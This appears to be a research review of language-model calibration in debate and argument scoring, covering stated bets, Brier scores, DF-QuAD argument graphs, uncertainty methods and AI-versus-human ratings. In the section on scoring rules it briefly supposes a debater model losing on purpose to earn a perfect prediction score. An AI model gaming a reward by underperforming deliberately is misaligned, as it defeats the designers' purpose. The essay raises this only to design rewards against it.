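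The size of the error affects the Brier score. If every debater bet 72.9%, the score would be 0.30. At 83.3% it would be 0.36, and at 50% it would be 0.25. But these figures assume that the bets carry no information about who will win, and a designer needs to find out whether that is true.

One could test how well debaters predict their own success by checking how often the side with the higher bet wins, then having the debaters swap sides on the same motion. Without the swap, a debater that only recognised the easier side of a motion would appear to judge its own arguments well. The test also needs reliable verdicts, but the AI jury in this experiment was inconsistent.

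### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the bets with 2026 models. The nearest test of a recent frontier model comes from mathematics, where results are easier to check. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, gave a probability for each, and then tried to prove or disprove them. The team removed 13 entries, mostly because the problem had already been solved or the statement was faulty.

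On the remaining 87 problems, the model's average stated probability was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, about what a debater would get by predicting an 82% chance of winning every debate and winning half of them. Yet its AUROC was 0.714, so it usually gave a higher probability to a problem it resolved than to one it didn't.

| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated probability | Share resolved |
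|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model resolved 4 of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time would do better to start with those 17. However, this is based on only nine successes, and some of them are related because one argument settled two problems and another settled three.

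The way the model chose the problems probably made its overconfidence look worse. When estimates contain random errors, the highest ones are more likely to be too high by chance. A filter that keeps only the debaters with the highest bets would have the same effect, so the bets that pass are likely to be more inflated than the rest.

In an extreme case, high confidence can be a sign of error. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) recorded language models' confidence when they tried to capture a piece in a game with hidden information. In one setup, only 1 of the 62 captures made with at least 50% stated confidence was correct. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.1445, compared with 0.0203 for treating every possibility as equally likely. Nearly all of the difference came from those confident captures. This result comes from one game, but a filter that kept the confident captures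 there would have kept almost only errors.

Other experiments have measured confidence in multi-agent debates, where models state how sure they are that an answer is right. Nobody has to lose in this kind of debate, so average confidence doesn't have to be 50%. Researchers can instead check whether models are more confident when their answers are correct. Stated confidence is often a poor guide to correctness. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), models gave 24,500 answers to exam questions before any debate, with an average confidence of 99.45 when they were right and 97.20 when they were wrong. Models that later changed their answers had been almost as confident as those that didn't.

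*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that between 78.5% and 95.6% of confidence scores, depending on the model, were exactly 100. A threshold can't separate answers that have the same score. In debate, a Ministral model solving hard arithmetic problems stated an average confidence of 98.1 but was right 14.4% of the time.

It is unclear whether debate makes these scores more or less useful. *The Cost of Consensus* compared debate with having models revise their answers alone. On one set of exam questions, a Qwen model's average confidence was 4.2 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones when it worked alone, but only 1.4 points higher after debate. The Llama and Ministral models showed the same pattern. But in *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), where models debated whether given evidence supported claims, the AUROC of confidence rose from 0.535 in the first round to 0.606 in the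 second.

The two results may be compatible. Confidence that clusters near 100 leaves a smaller gap between right and wrong answers, but it can still rank them roughly correctly. Even so, an AUROC of 0.606 is weak. In the same experiment, a model's second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with its first-round confidence but at only 0.10 with being correct. Answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more were right about 58% of the time, slightly less often than answers with a stated confidence of 60% to 70%.

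Rising confidence can be reasonable when debaters are trying to agree. If two models reach the same answer by different routes, each has some new evidence that it is right. *CRAwDAD* (2025), which had two models discuss questions about cause and effect, found a sharp rise in confidence in the answer they agreed on. A model that changed its answer usually became more confident, and one that kept its answer didn't become less confident. The models also tended to be persuaded more by arguments with higher stated confidence, but the experiment couldn't show whether this was because of the number or because those arguments were better. If it was the number, sharing inflated scores could spread errors. In 577 cases, the discussion corrected a first speaker that was wrong with over 90% confidence. A filter that skipped debate whenever the first speaker was that confident would have left those errors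 in place.

### Human debaters

Human debaters are overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen compare their models with American college debaters, who on average predicted a 65% chance of winning. That is closer to 50% than the models' average of 72.9%, and the debaters' individual predictions varied much more. This variation could make their predictions useful for ranking, but doesn't guarantee it.

*A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance* also found that those debaters stayed overconfident as they gained experience, but their predictions became more accurate. People who see the result of every debate can therefore learn to tell which debates they are more likely to win and still overestimate their chances overall.

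In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) studied why arguing a case might make people more confident in it. They used four international competitions that assigned debaters to sides at random. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before speaking, they estimated the chance that their side of the motion would win most of the other debates in that round. Because the estimate excluded their own debate, it measured their confidence in the position rather than in their own skill.

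Debaters became more confident in whichever side they had drawn, and more likely to believe factual claims that helped it. The difference between the two sides was about a quarter of a standard deviation on both measures. An hour of debate did not noticeably reduce this difference, even though debaters counted more arguments for the other side afterwards than before. Schwardmann and colleagues attribute part of the effect to people spending more effort during preparation on finding arguments for their own side, then failing to allow for this when they judge the two cases.

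Wanting to persuade others may itself make people more confident. In Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017), *Deception and Self-Deception*, half the participants learned after a difficult test that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well. This half became more confident in their results than the other participants, even when reporting their beliefs privately.

A language model could show something similar to the preparation effect, since a debater bets after writing several paragraphs for one side. Researchers could test this by giving the full exchange to a copy of the model that has written nothing and asking it to estimate each side's chance of winning separately. If the two estimates averaged about 50%, that would suggest that writing the case had caused the inflation. If they were as high as the debaters' own bets, the problem would be with how the model states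 probabilities in general.

### Prompts that lower the bets

The simplest remedy is to change the instructions. Telling identical copies that they had an even chance of winning lowered their average bet after the third speech from 75.2% to 57.1% and reduced the rise in their bets over the debate from 11.1 points to 7.1. Prasad and Nguyen tried other prompts, including asking the debater why it might lose, putting the question in the third person, and describing the opponent as highly skilled.

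Researchers have long studied the effects of having people ask why they might lose. Hu and Simmons (2019) call this "considering the alternative" and cite experiments in which it reduced overconfidence and made judgments more accurate. Asking this could also help a debater by making it look for weaknesses it would otherwise ignore. A debater with a serious weakness should then lower its bet more than a debater without one, which would improve the ranking.

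A prompt about the opponent's skill is less promising. If both sides receive it, both have a reason to bet less, regardless of what they have written. The average may move closer to 50% while the order of the bets stays the same. Subtracting 23 points from every opening bet would achieve the same result without a prompt. If debaters followed the prompt about even odds perfectly, it would be worse than subtraction, because they would all bet 50 and their bets would no longer distinguish between them.

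Any test of these prompts should therefore compare the bets with the verdicts before and after the change. A lower average is not enough.

### Giving debaters a reason to be accurate

The debaters in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment gained nothing by betting accurately and lost nothing by betting too much. A proper scoring rule fixes this by making the true estimate the most profitable one to report. Schwardmann and colleagues used a quadratic rule. If r is the stated probability and R is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the person being tested receives a prize with probability

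1 − (R − r)²

Suppose that a debater believes its chance of winning is p. Its expected chance of the prize is

1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

The debater can change only the last term, which is smallest when r = p. A debater that believes it has an even chance of winning gets the prize 75% of the time if it bets 50%, but only 64% of the time if it bets 83%. The penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, so small exaggerations lower the chance of getting the prize only slightly.

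A scoring rule can stop people from misreporting their beliefs, but it can't correct those beliefs. Schwardmann and colleagues raised the prize from 5 to 50 euros at two of the competitions and found no significant reduction in self-persuasion. Money did have an effect, however, in an experiment by Hoelzl and Rustichini, described by Econlib. People chose whether a reward would depend on their own test result. On a hard test, 56% chose this when the reward was imaginary, compared with 39% when it was real money.

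The size of a language model's bet can indicate how likely its prediction is to be right, even when the money is imaginary. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), three models predicted whether six others would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly. In one condition they only predicted yes or no, and in the other they also bet fictional coins on each prediction, starting with a million. Accuracy was 79.1% without betting and 81.5% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). Predictions with bets of at most 1,000 coins were right 73.9% of the time, while 168 of the 170 predictions with bets of 40,000 coins or more were right.

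These payoffs were not a proper scoring rule. A bet of s coins at even odds earns s(2p − 1) on average, where p is the probability of winning. To maximize its expected coins, a model should therefore bet the maximum on any prediction to which it assigns a probability above one half. The limited budget may have made the bets informative. Each round had 150 predictions and a maximum bet of 100,000 coins on each, so a model with a million coins could place only ten maximum bets and had to choose the predictions with the highest probabilities.

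A debate system could copy this by giving a debater a fixed budget to spread over all its arguments. But Todasco's models were predicting other models' answers, and they learned the results after each round. Models in the comparison condition also weren't asked for probabilities, so the experiment can't show that coins work better than asking how likely each prediction is to be right.

A payoff has more effect in training, because the reward changes the model. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* uses reinforcement learning to teach agents to state calibrated confidence from 0 to 10 during a debate, and then to use one another's scores. Those agents all try to find the right answer. But in a debate with a winner and a loser, a scoring rule lets a debater guarantee itself a perfect score by betting 0 and losing on purpose.

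The reward for winning has to be large enough that debaters don't lose on purpose to get a perfect prediction score. Suppose a win earns W and the quadratic score is multiplied by k. A debater with probability p of winning that tries to win and reports p honestly expects pW + k(1 − p(1 − p)), while one that predicts a loss with certainty and loses on purpose gets k. Trying to win has the higher expected reward whenever W is greater than k(1 − p). A win worth at least as much as a perfect score is therefore enough for any debater with some chance of winning.

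## Models that score the strength of arguments they wrote

A debater's bet is a single number for its whole case, whereas Argumentative LLMs, the argument-graph system from Freedman and colleagues, needs a base score for each argument. Its verdict therefore depends on how well the model judges each argument it wrote.

### From arguments to a verdict

The shallow version of the graph has one short argument for the claim and one against it. The model can output "N/A" if it finds no valid argument on one side. The deep version adds an argument for and an argument against each of those two, which makes seven nodes including the claim.

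Another prompt then gives the model each argument and the statement it supports or attacks. The model rates how confident it is, from 0% to 100%, that the argument makes a compelling case. The prompt tells the model to consider how well the argument supports or refutes the statement and whether the argument is accurate and truthful. The base score therefore mixes support with the truth of the premises, and it doesn't show how much each contributed. The claim also needs a starting score, which Freedman and colleagues either fixed at 0.5 or set by asking the model how confident it was in the claim.

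The last step uses a formula called DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate. It combines the strengths v₁, …, vₙ of all the supporters of a statement into one number, s:

s = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ)

The same calculation for the attackers gives a. A side with no arguments gets 0. If the statement's base score is b, its final strength is

b + (1 − b)(s − a) if s is at least a

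b − b(a − s) if a is larger

Stronger support closes part of the gap between b and 1, and stronger attack removes part of b, so the result always stays between 0 and 1.

For example, a claim that starts at 0.5, with a supporter at 0.8 and an attacker at 0.6, has a final strength of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the system labels the claim true. If the model also writes an argument for the supporter at 0.5 and one against it at 0.9, the supporter falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48, which is weaker than the attacker. The claim then falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.44, so the label changes to false.

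The arguments had little effect in the example about Kepler's works, where a supporting argument scored 0.85, an attacking argument scored 0.70, and the claim finished at 0.75. Under the formula, they would raise a claim from 0.5 to only 0.575. To finish at 0.75, the claim must have started at about 0.71, so the system would have called it true without any arguments.

In another of Freedman and colleagues' examples, the model gave a score of 0.9 to an attacking argument that contained a fallacy, and the system wrongly labelled the claim false. Lowering that score to 0.5 corrected the label. Freedman and colleagues prove that, under DF-QuAD, raising the score of an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's final strength. This makes the effect of corrections predictable without improving the accuracy of the original scores.

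The final strength also depends on the formula. Sukpanichnant, Rapberger and Toni (2024), whose system *PeerArg* uses a paper's reviews to predict whether a conference will accept it, apply two formulas to the same small graph of arguments and base scores. An argument with a base score of 0.7 ends with a strength of 0.504 under DF-QuAD and 0.653 under a formula modelled on a neural network.

### Saturation

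DF-QuAD was easy to follow with one argument on each side. With several arguments per side, the combined strengths quickly approach 1, and the difference between the two sides almost disappears. Each claim in this table starts at 0.5.

| Supporters | Attackers | Combined support | Combined attack | Final strength of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one at 0.8 | one at 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| three at 0.8 | three at 0.7 | 0.992 | 0.973 | 0.5095 |
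| three at 0.9 | three at 0.4 | 0.999 | 0.784 | 0.6075 |
| one at 0.85 | three at 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.875 | 0.4875 |

If each side has three arguments instead of one, with the same scores, the effect on the claim falls from 0.05 to less than 0.01. In the last row, three mediocre arguments outweigh one good one.

If a claim starts at 0.5, both sides have the same number of arguments, and each side's arguments all have the same score, saturation doesn't change the label, because the stronger side still wins slightly. Saturation can change the label if the claim starts anywhere else. Suppose a claim starts at 0.6, its supporters score 0.6 and its attackers score 0.8. With one supporter and one attacker, the claim falls to 0.48 and the label is false. With three of each, it falls only to 0.566, so the label is true, which matches the model's first guess.

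The expression for s is also the probability that at least one of several independent events happens. Arguments from one model are often not independent, because the model can easily make the same point in different words. For example, three versions of a point that deserves a score of 0.5 together score 0.875.

Overconfidence does less damage here than it did to the debaters' bets, at least in small graphs. If the model adds 0.15 to the scores of a supporter at 0.8 and an attacker at 0.6, the difference between them remains 0.2 and the claim still ends at 0.6. But with three arguments on each side, the same inflation can lower the claim's score from 0.528 to 0.508. If each side has an argument with a score of 1, both combined strengths are 1 and the claim keeps its starting score, regardless of the other arguments.

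### Asking for a score compared with measuring it

Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, tested whether more elaborate methods of measuring a model's confidence give better base scores than asking the model for a number. They used three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini) and three datasets of 500 claims each, covering common misconceptions, questions that need several steps of reasoning, and medical exam problems. They ran each model on each dataset in four settings, with a shallow or deep graph and a starting score for the claim of either 0.5 or the model's own estimate, for a total of 36 configurations.

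The three rival methods all have the model write ten versions of an argument and measure how much they differ, on the theory that a model's output varies less when its confidence is high. Semantic entropy groups versions with the same meaning, uses token probabilities to estimate the probability p of each group, and calculates −Σ p log p, which is zero if every version means the same thing. Eccentricity represents the versions as points, with similar ones close together, and measures how far the points lie from their centre. LUQ uses a separate language model to estimate how strongly the versions in each pair agree with or contradict each other, then averages the results.

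Simply asking for a confidence gave the highest accuracy in 25 of the 36 configurations, including one tie, and was not significantly worse than the best method in the other 11. LUQ was best in ten, and eccentricity in one. Semantic entropy was best in one of the 24 configurations where it could run, since it needs token probabilities that the team could not get for GPT-4o mini. These are the accuracies on the misconceptions dataset with the shallow graph:

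| Method | Llama, claim at 0.5 | Llama, estimated start | Gemma, claim at 0.5 | Gemma, estimated start | GPT-4o mini, claim at 0.5 | GPT-4o mini, estimated start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | 62.6% | 66.4% | 68.2% | 73.2% | 74.8% | 81.6% |
| Semantic entropy | 60.4% | 65.0% | 51.6% | 74.6% | – | – |
| Eccentricity | 51.4% | 60.6% | 50.4% | 71.4% | 51.2% | 72.2% |
| LUQ | 55.6% | 66.8% | 56.0% | 71.4% | 61.0% | 78.0% |

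Half the claims in each dataset are true, so guessing would give 50%. With GPT-4o mini and a claim that starts at 0.5, eccentricity is barely better than guessing. Its 72.2% in the next column comes almost entirely from the model's initial estimate of the claim. The configurations that start at 0.5 are therefore the better test of argument scores, and asking the model did best in 16 of those 18, including the tie. It did best in only nine of the 18 that start from an estimate.

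Zhou and colleagues also treated the claim's final strength as a probability and calculated Brier scores. Asking still came first, but less clearly, with the best score in 18 of the 36 configurations, compared with nine for LUQ, seven for semantic entropy and two for eccentricity. In 11 configurations, asking scored worse than the 0.25 for always answering 0.5. Its worst score was 0.353, for Gemma on the medical claims with the deep graph and an estimated start. Gemma's verdicts there were right 58.2% of the time, so the final strengths must have been much too extreme.

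The comparison used small models that are now old, and Zhou and colleagues ran each configuration once. With 500 claims, an accuracy of about 65% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a small real disadvantage could easily fail to reach significance.

The comparison may also have been unfair to the rivals, whose raw scores don't run from 0 to 1. Zhou and colleagues sorted those scores into 20 bins, with the same number in each, and spaced the bins evenly from 0 to 1. This puts about half of all arguments below 0.5, even if nearly all of them are good. The team acknowledges that this probably made the rivals perform worse.

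I expect the rival methods to work less well on arguments than on factual answers. A model is unsure if it gives ten different answers to "What is the capital of Australia?", but it may give ten different arguments against smoking simply because it knows ten good ones.

### Whether a correct verdict means well-scored arguments

Freedman and colleagues judged the scores by the accuracy of the final verdicts because they expected people to disagree too much about the strength of individual arguments. Zhou and colleagues add that this method needs labels only for the claims, and that arguments for a wrong conclusion should generally be less convincing. These points are reasonable, but a system can reach the right verdict even when it scores the arguments badly.

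A scorer could ignore what the arguments say and give 0.9 to any argument for the side it would have picked without them, and 0.2 to any argument for the other side. With one argument per side, its verdicts would be exactly as accurate as those picks, but it would give 0.9 to the weak argument about the uncle who smoked. A scorer that rates both arguments correctly will reach the wrong verdict if the claim is true but the model wrote a poor argument for it and a plausible one against it.

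The original experiments suggest that the arguments added little to the model's stated confidence in a claim. Freedman and colleagues tested 22 combinations of model and dataset. Adding a shallow graph of arguments to the confidence estimate raised accuracy by an average of about 0.3 percentage points over the estimate alone. It helped in ten cases, hurt in six and made no difference in six. When the claim started at 0.5, so that its final score depended only on the arguments, accuracy was about 5.5 points lower than with the confidence estimate alone. For GPT-4o, the largest model they tested, accuracy on medical claims was 82% with the confidence estimate, 83% with the graph added and 74% with the graph alone.

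A newer model shows a similar pattern. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to predict the outcomes of real debates and discussions, such as which side won over more of an audience or whether Wikipedia's editors deleted an article. Over 2,186 cases, the model was right 74.4% of the time when asked directly. With Argumentative LLMs and a neutral start, accuracy was 65.7% for the shallow graph and 64.6% for the deep one.

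Han and colleagues then built a better version, in which the model writes arguments from the point of view of each speaker in the debate. It also scores the validity of an argument separately from the validity of its link to the statement it supports or attacks. The formula multiplies the two, so an argument that is true but irrelevant counts for little. For the claim's starting score, they tried both 0.5 and a probability from a separate "decision model", which chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. With the deep graph, the accuracies were:

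| Claim's starting score | One score per argument | Separate scores for argument and link |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72.4% | 74.8% |
| Decision model's probability | 76.7% | 78.4% |

Separate scores helped in both rows, which suggests that the original prompt did worse partly because it asked about two things at once. But the decision model alone was right 77.0% of the time. Adding the whole graph raised that by only 1.4 points with separate scores and lowered it by 0.3 with one score per argument. Most of the benefit came when the decision model was unsure. When it was at least 80% confident, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

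The choice of arguments mattered more than the scoring. The system that got 72.4% in the table uses a neutral start and one score per argument, as does the argumentative LLM that got 64.6%. The main difference is that the first system's arguments come from the speakers' perspectives. These results are for predictions about who persuaded whom, so they don't measure how well the scores would separate true claims from false ones.

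### Learning the scores

If prompted scores are weak, a designer can train a model to produce better ones. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*. Every claim starts with a strength of 0.5 and can have any number of supporting and attacking arguments. Their system labels a claim true if its final strength is at least 2/3, false if it is at most 1/3, and uncertain otherwise.

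An added output layer first learns to copy the scores that Qwen gave when prompted. The whole scorer is then trained on claims with known labels. It rates all the arguments for a claim and against it, and DF-QuAD uses those ratings to calculate the claim's strength. The loss is the squared difference between that strength and 1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one or 0.5 for an uncertain one. Because DF-QuAD is differentiable, training can calculate how a small change in each argument's score would affect the loss, so nobody has to label the individual arguments.

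They tested the scorers on 750 claims split equally among the three labels and on 1,746 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset. The AVeriTeC column gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the three labels. All the scorers rated the same arguments, which Qwen had written.

| Source of the base scores | Accuracy on 750 claims | Balanced accuracy on AVeriTeC | Ranking of arguments |
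|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every argument | 55.5% | 40.5% | – |
| Prompting Qwen | 58.5% | 40.6% | 0.878 |
| Training on verdicts, with arguments by Qwen | 58.8% | 41.5% | 0.525 |
| The same, with ranking and consistency training | 59.0% | 47.1% | 0.944 |
| Training on verdicts, with arguments by GPT-5 | 67.7% | 46.0% | 0.709 |
| The same, with ranking and consistency training | 58.4% | 46.6% | 0.921 |

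If every argument has a score of 0.5, the verdict depends only on the number of arguments on each side. Qwen's prompted scores were three points better than these uniform scores on one dataset and 0.1 points better on the other, and the confidence intervals overlap. So a system that only counted arguments could have done nearly as well.

Training helped much more. The best scorer reached 67.7% on the 750 claims, compared with 63.5% for Qwen labelling the claims directly and 65.9% for Qwen trained to do so. The 1.8-point lead over the trained Qwen is too small to be sure of, but readers can also inspect and change the argument-based system's scores.

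Those scores call for caution because training that makes a scorer's verdicts on claims more accurate can make it worse at ranking arguments. To test ranking, GPT-5 wrote sets of four arguments for the same side of a claim, from strongest to weakest, and the team kept only the sets that Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice put in the same order. The last column of the table gives each scorer's rank correlation with that order, where 1 is a perfect match. Prompted scores reached 0.878. Training on verdicts lowered this to 0.525 or 0.709, even though one of the trained scorers had the most accurate verdicts on the 750 claims.

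Freedman and colleagues suggest that noise in the ranking data may be partly responsible. Another possible explanation is the training objective. If a true claim has three equally strong attackers, then even with perfect support, the system can label the claim true only if each attacker scores about 0.31 or less. The loss therefore rewards the scorer for lowering the scores of all arguments on the losing side, including good ones, and does little to reward it for distinguishing between two arguments on the same side.

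Additional training on ranked arguments raised the correlation to above 0.92. The training also included sets of paraphrases, to teach the scorer to give an argument the same score however it was worded. Prompted scores for paraphrases had an average variance of 0.013, a typical deviation of about 0.11, which is large enough to reverse many close verdicts. The trained scorers had a variance of between 0.005 and 0.008. But for the scorer that had learned from GPT-5's arguments, the additional training also lowered accuracy on the 750 claims from 67.7% to 58.4%. A designer may have to choose between the most accurate verdicts and the scores that best describe the arguments. The reference ranking is also only the shared opinion of two AI models, and people might rank the arguments differently.

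### Token probabilities

A model's token probabilities might show uncertainty that its text doesn't express. *The Confident Liar* and *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate*, both by Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), tested whether these probabilities predict the quality of an argument. In the debates, GPT-4o mini played an advocate, who argued for the strengths of a school student's essay, and a critic, who replied by pointing out the essay's weaknesses. GPT-5-mini then rated each argument from 1 to 3 on instruction-following, justification and use of evidence. It also flagged critical failures, such as invented evidence or a serious contradiction.

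The team tested many summaries of the token probabilities, including the average over the whole argument and the range over its first three tokens, to find which best predicted GPT-5-mini's ratings.

| | Advocate | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with rated quality | 0.335 | 0.177 |
| AUROC for critical failures | 0.804 | 0.634 |

The advocate's AUROC of 0.804 is high enough to help a designer decide which arguments to check. The correlations with quality are much weaker, and even for the advocate, token probabilities account for only about a ninth of the variation in rank.

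Keramati and colleagues explain the difference between the advocate and the critic by their typical mistakes. The advocate tended to exaggerate or invent evidence, and a model often gives low probability to words it invents. The critic's most common mistake was to comment on placeholders such as "@CAPS1", which replace names in the essays, even though it had been instructed to ignore them. A model can break a rule like this without any sign of uncertainty. If this explanation is right, token probabilities detect invented evidence better than they detect bad reasoning in general.

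These results are probably too optimistic. Each figure averages the best result from two sets of essays, and the team chose the best summary after seeing the results, whereas a designer would have to choose one in advance. The best summary also differed between the two sets. For the advocate's critical failures, it was the highest probability among the first three tokens in one set (AUROC 0.849) and the median of the first five in the other (AUROC 0.759). It is unclear what the first three tokens could show about an argument that the model has barely begun.

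The measure of quality has its own problems, because it relies on ratings from another AI model, GPT-5-mini. That model gave the top mark for evidence to 93.1% of arguments, which leaves little variation to predict. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that the two models may agree partly because they are similar, since both come from OpenAI. They also say that people still need to check the ratings. They planned to test mathematics and factual questions, where the right answers are known, but reported results only for essays.

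Neither study compared token probabilities with stated confidence, so they don't show which is better. The closest comparison is Zhou and colleagues' test of semantic entropy, which uses token probabilities and rarely did better than asking the model how confident it was. But semantic entropy measures how much the model's arguments vary in meaning, whereas Keramati and colleagues measured how predictable the words of one argument were.

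In 2024, Freedman and colleagues suggested a third use that combines the two approaches. When a model states a score, it also assigns probabilities to the other scores it could have stated. If it gives 60% to "90" and 40% to "80", the weighted average is 86. Using this average as the score would separate many arguments that now share a round number, and it would reflect the model's uncertainty about the argument's quality rather than about the wording.

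### Separating the author from the scorer

In the systems described so far, the model scores an argument in response to a separate prompt. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) describes software in which the agent that writes an argument also gives it a base score. The agents propose labels for industrial data, such as which temperature a sensor measures, and a person reviews the arguments before the system saves a label.

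Akhtar and Freeman warn that the resulting strengths are only for comparing candidates and are not calibrated probabilities. Their formula also gives an author a way to win without inflating any scores. It repeatedly updates the strength of each argument x:

new strength of x = sig(base score of x + 0.3 × total strength of its supporters − 0.3 × total strength of its attackers)

Here sig(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. An argument with no supporters or attackers ends at 0.50 if its base score is 0 and at 0.73 if its base score is 1. The system then adds up the strengths of the arguments for each candidate label and subtracts the strengths of those against it. A worthless argument correctly scored 0 therefore still adds about 0.50, whereas it would add nothing under DF-QuAD, and two such arguments outweigh one perfect argument.

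Akhtar and Freeman propose that a separate model score the arguments, using written criteria that first check whether the cited source applies to the case. They also want independent reviewers to test whether the scores are repeatable and improve decisions. A separate scorer would prevent a model from favouring its own writing, but when Han and colleagues had the decision model score the arguments as well as the claim, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 76.5%. The drop shows that a designer has to test a replacement scorer, though it doesn't show that models score their own arguments well, because the two models differ in more than which one wrote the arguments.

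Another option is to avoid scoring arguments individually. *ART* (Adaptive Reasoning Trees), a claim-checking system, has a judge model compare arguments in pairs and calculates their strengths from the results. The judge only picks the better argument in each pair, so it can't inflate both. However, one argument will usually win even when both are poor, and the comparison alone can't show that both are weak.

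## AI ratings of arguments compared with human ratings

A separate scorer is only useful if it can tell good arguments from bad ones. Researchers usually test this by comparing AI ratings with human ratings, even though people often disagree about argument quality.

In an early comparison, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues had two models from 2023, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, rate the debate-portal texts from Wachsmuth and colleagues' study. Each model rated every text on all 15 dimensions of quality at least three times. The overall alpha across a model's repeated ratings was between 0.73 and 0.99, depending on the model and the prompt, compared with 0.40 for the three experts and 0.37 for the students. The models' ratings were therefore much more repeatable, but this is not evidence that they were accurate, since a judge that only counted words would also agree with itself perfectly.

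Mirzakhmedova and colleagues tested accuracy only on texts to which all the experts, or all the students, had given the same score. PaLM 2 generally matched these ratings better than GPT-3.5 did, with an alpha of up to 0.71 for appropriateness and global relevance. GPT-3.5 disagreed systematically with the experts about sufficiency, which includes whether the premises are enough to justify the conclusion. A filter for well-supported arguments depends on that judgment. PaLM 2 gave no rating in about 23% of cases, mostly because of its content rules.

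Adding ratings from five runs of PaLM 2 to those of three experts raised alpha from 0.40 to 0.50, but this is weak evidence that the model agreed with the experts, because ten of the 28 pairs of raters compare PaLM 2 with itself. Adding a single PaLM 2 rating lowered alpha to 0.37.

### Agreement with one person and with the average

Later models do better, at least on whole speeches. In 2025, researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and IBM had 23 models rate 631 opening speeches on 76 debate topics. Human experts had delivered 152, and the other 479 came from automatic systems, including IBM's Project Debater, built to debate people, and programs based on GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 by how strongly they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its topic. The AI judges received nearly the same instructions.

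The human raters had low agreement with each other, with a kappa of only 0.24. To see whether an AI judge could replace one of them, the team took pairs of people who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches, replaced one person with the AI judge, and recalculated kappa. Some AI judges agreed with the remaining person about as well as another person did, and Qwen 2.5 72B agreed better.

Because any two people had rated few of the same speeches, the team also compared every judge with the average of all 15 ratings. They used Kendall's tau-c, a version of tau for rating scales with different numbers of levels.

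| AI judge | Tau-c with the average human rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 |
| o3 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 |

The team did not calculate tau for individual people, but we can estimate how well one person would do. If we treat the kappa of 0.24 as the correlation between any two raters, one person's correlation with the average of 15 others is

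0.24 × √15 ÷ √(1 + 14 × 0.24) ≈ 0.45

Tau is usually lower than an ordinary correlation on the same data, so a judge with a tau of 0.66 probably predicts the group's opinion considerably better than a typical member of the group does. A judge can do this because much of the disagreement between people is individual noise, and averaging 15 ratings removes most of it.

Averaging helped the AI judges less. The average rating from the 15 strongest judges reached 0.66, no better than GPT-4.1 alone. The judges probably make many of the same errors, which averaging can't remove.

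Kappa and tau can also rank judges differently. Llama 3.1 8B had a higher kappa than Llama 3.1 70B, although its tau was much lower. Kappa depends on how often the judge uses each score, so it favours a judge that uses the scale as people do, even if that judge ranks the arguments less well.

### The right order at the wrong level

The stronger judges generally scored speeches lower than people did, especially speeches from automatic systems. Qwen 2.5 72B gave the human experts' speeches an average of about 4, similar to the average from people. It gave one set of GPT-2 speeches an average of about 1.5, almost two points below the human average.

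Tau ignores this difference because it depends only on the order of the speeches. A filter with a fixed cut-off does not. In this invented example, the judge and the human raters put five speeches in the same order, so tau is 1:

| Speech | Average human rating | AI judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| B | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| C | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| D | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| E | 2.8 | 1.2 |

With a cut-off of 3, speeches A, B, C and D pass on the human ratings, but only A and B pass on the AI judge's ratings. Filtering by the judge's ratings therefore discards half of the speeches that people would have passed.

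Adding a constant to the judge's scores doesn't fully fix this. The judge's average is 0.98 points below the human average, and adding 0.98 to every score lifts C past the cut-off but leaves D below it, at 2.88. The judge also spreads its scores more widely than people do, so low scores need a larger correction. Lowering the cut-off to 1.5 would reproduce the human selection exactly, but a designer needs human ratings for a sample of speeches to find that value.

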